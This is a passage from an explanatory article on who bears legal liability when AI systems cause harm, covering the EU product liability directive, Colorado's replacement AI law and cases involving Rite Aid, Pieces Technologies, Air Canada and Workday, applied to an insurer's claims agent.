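Under the directive, a court considers a product's instructions and warnings when deciding whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect. Leaving out a necessary warning can therefore help show that a product is defective. But according to the directive's introduction, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. If a medical device often recommends a fatal dose, its maker can't escape liability by printing "check all doses" on the box.

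Manufacturers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a defect wasn't there when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from a later update that the manufacturer controlled, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An AI supplier that keeps control of its software therefore can't rely only on tests done at launch.

Courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. A manufacturer can't use contract terms, such as the caps in suppliers' business terms, to limit what it owes an injured person.

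Still, the directive would do little for a household whose insurance claim was wrongly refused, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI. The household would have to rely on its policy and on national law.

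### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the 2024 version required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and required annual impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

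The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in fields such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) divides the work like this:

| Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Describe intended uses, known harmful uses and known limits | Tell people that it uses such a tool |
| Describe the kinds of training data, as far as it knows them | Explain an unfavourable decision, and the tool's part in it, within 30 days |
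| Give instructions for use, monitoring and human review | Offer a human review of an unfavourable decision, where commercially reasonable |
| Give notice of important updates within a reasonable time | Let people correct inaccurate personal data |
| Keep records for three years | Keep records for three years |

The developer has to disclose the limits it knows about, but the law doesn't require the developer or the deployer to run tests that would find more. The law is stricter about human review. The reviewer needs training, access to the main evidence and the power to change the decision, and must not simply default to the tool's output. A claims handler who approved 200 refusals an hour would be unlikely to meet these requirements.

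In Colorado, if a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, a court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended or agreed. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, unless it is a developer that supplied the required documents and the deployer used the tool for something the developer hadn't intended. Whether an indemnity is valid can therefore depend on whether the developer handed over a fact sheet.

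Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff. A company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first. Complying with the law is not a defence to a claim under a different law.

Most of this wouldn't apply to the insurer, even though the law covers insurance claims. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on unfair discrimination by algorithms automatically count as compliant in their insurance business. That exemption is for insurers, so an integrator selling claims agents in Colorado would apparently still owe its customers the documents.

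### A pharmacy, a hospital supplier, an airline and a hiring platform

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. The Commission alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked the false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in a December 2023 settlement.

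One of Rite Aid's suppliers had refused in its contract to promise that the system was accurate. The disclaimer may have protected the supplier, but it did not excuse Rite Aid, and the Commission cited it against the company. A customer that signs such a term has been warned that nobody is vouching for the product.

The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies concerned the supplier's claims to its customers. Pieces sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. To support such a rate, a supplier would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

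Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty in its September 2024 settlement with Texas. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises, or to have an independent auditor support the figure. It also had to tell customers about the product's known limits and potentially harmful uses. The settlement in effect required Pieces to publish a fact sheet, much as federal rules briefly did for hospital software.

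The Air Canada case ended in a ruling, though from a small-claims tribunal. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct rule. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on that page.

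In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The airline had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't decide whether Air Canada could recover anything from a supplier.

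In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American federal court is considering whether job applicants can sue a supplier of hiring software directly. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and says it screened out applicants because of race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. Workday denies the allegations, and neither ruling decided whether its software discriminated.

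If the agent theory succeeds, suppliers will find it harder to argue that they only sold a tool. But the case rests on employment law, so a household couldn't assume the same theory would work against the integrator of a claims agent.

### The same document can help either side

In a dispute, lawyers will read the supplier's checklists, fact sheets and test results to find out who knew what. Here is how some of the insurer's documents might count:

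| Document | Whom it could help | Whom it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A fact sheet warning that the agent often refuses valid storm claims | The integrator, which gave a warning | The insurer, if it let the agent decide storm claims anyway |
| A report of a fair test on 1,550 valid claims, which the agent passed | The insurer, as evidence of care | The integrator, if it knew of a fault that the test couldn't reveal |
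| A report showing eight wrongful refusals per 1,000 against a limit of five, followed by a launch | Households and regulators | The insurer, which knew about the danger |
| The integrator's own test in which forged invoices triggered payments, left off the fact sheet | The insurer | The integrator, which knew and gave no warning |
| A ticked line confirming that the agent resists forged invoices, with no test behind it | The integrator, at least at first | The insurer, which confirmed something it hadn't checked |

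Warnings work best between companies. An insurer that receives a precise warning about storm claims can send those claims to its handlers. A household that never saw the integrator's fact sheet can't act on it, so the sheet wouldn't help the insurer against a claimant. A court might also give a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" less weight than a specific figure.

A test report is evidence of care only if the test was relevant. If the insurer tested 1,550 claims but none from people who had been in hospital, a critic could ask why it didn't test an exception written in its own policy. The AI Act and Colorado's new law don't treat a passed test as proof that the customer took reasonable care. Colorado's earlier law, now repealed, would have presumed reasonable care if a company had followed the required steps.

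Managers might prefer not to test, since a bad result can prove that the company knew about a danger. But in Rite Aid, the Commission treated the lack of testing as a failure in itself. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they discover their own violation through testing. The defence wouldn't cover an ordinary wrongful refusal, because the law bans only a few kinds of conduct, such as deliberately developing AI to discriminate unlawfully.

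No court appears to have decided a dispute between an AI supplier and a customer over a test kit or checklist that missed a failure. The insurer can't know how much weight a court would give its signature on the line about forged invoices, or whether a judge would ask if the insurer had any way to check. Until a court decides such a case, the insurer would be wise to sign only for what its own staff have tested.

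### The 40 hospital claims

For the 40 people who were in hospital, liability depends more on the cause of the mistake than on the test score. If the insurer gave the agent an old policy wording without the exception, it broke a condition of use and will probably bear the cost. If the integrator instructed the agent to refuse every claim after 30 days, the insurer has a good case against the integrator, up to any limit in their contract. The developer would have a strong defence either way, since its model followed the instructions it was given.

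The insurer can prove which of these happened only if someone kept the instructions and policy wordings the agent used on the day of each refusal. The contract should require the integrator to keep those records for at least as long as a household can bring a claim, and to hand them over in a dispute. It should also name the losses the integrator will cover, such as the cost of rereading refusals after a fault in its instructions, and set a limit based on how large those losses could be. A limit of one year's fees may be far too low. The insurer is best placed to negotiate these terms before it signs, while the integrator still wants the sale.
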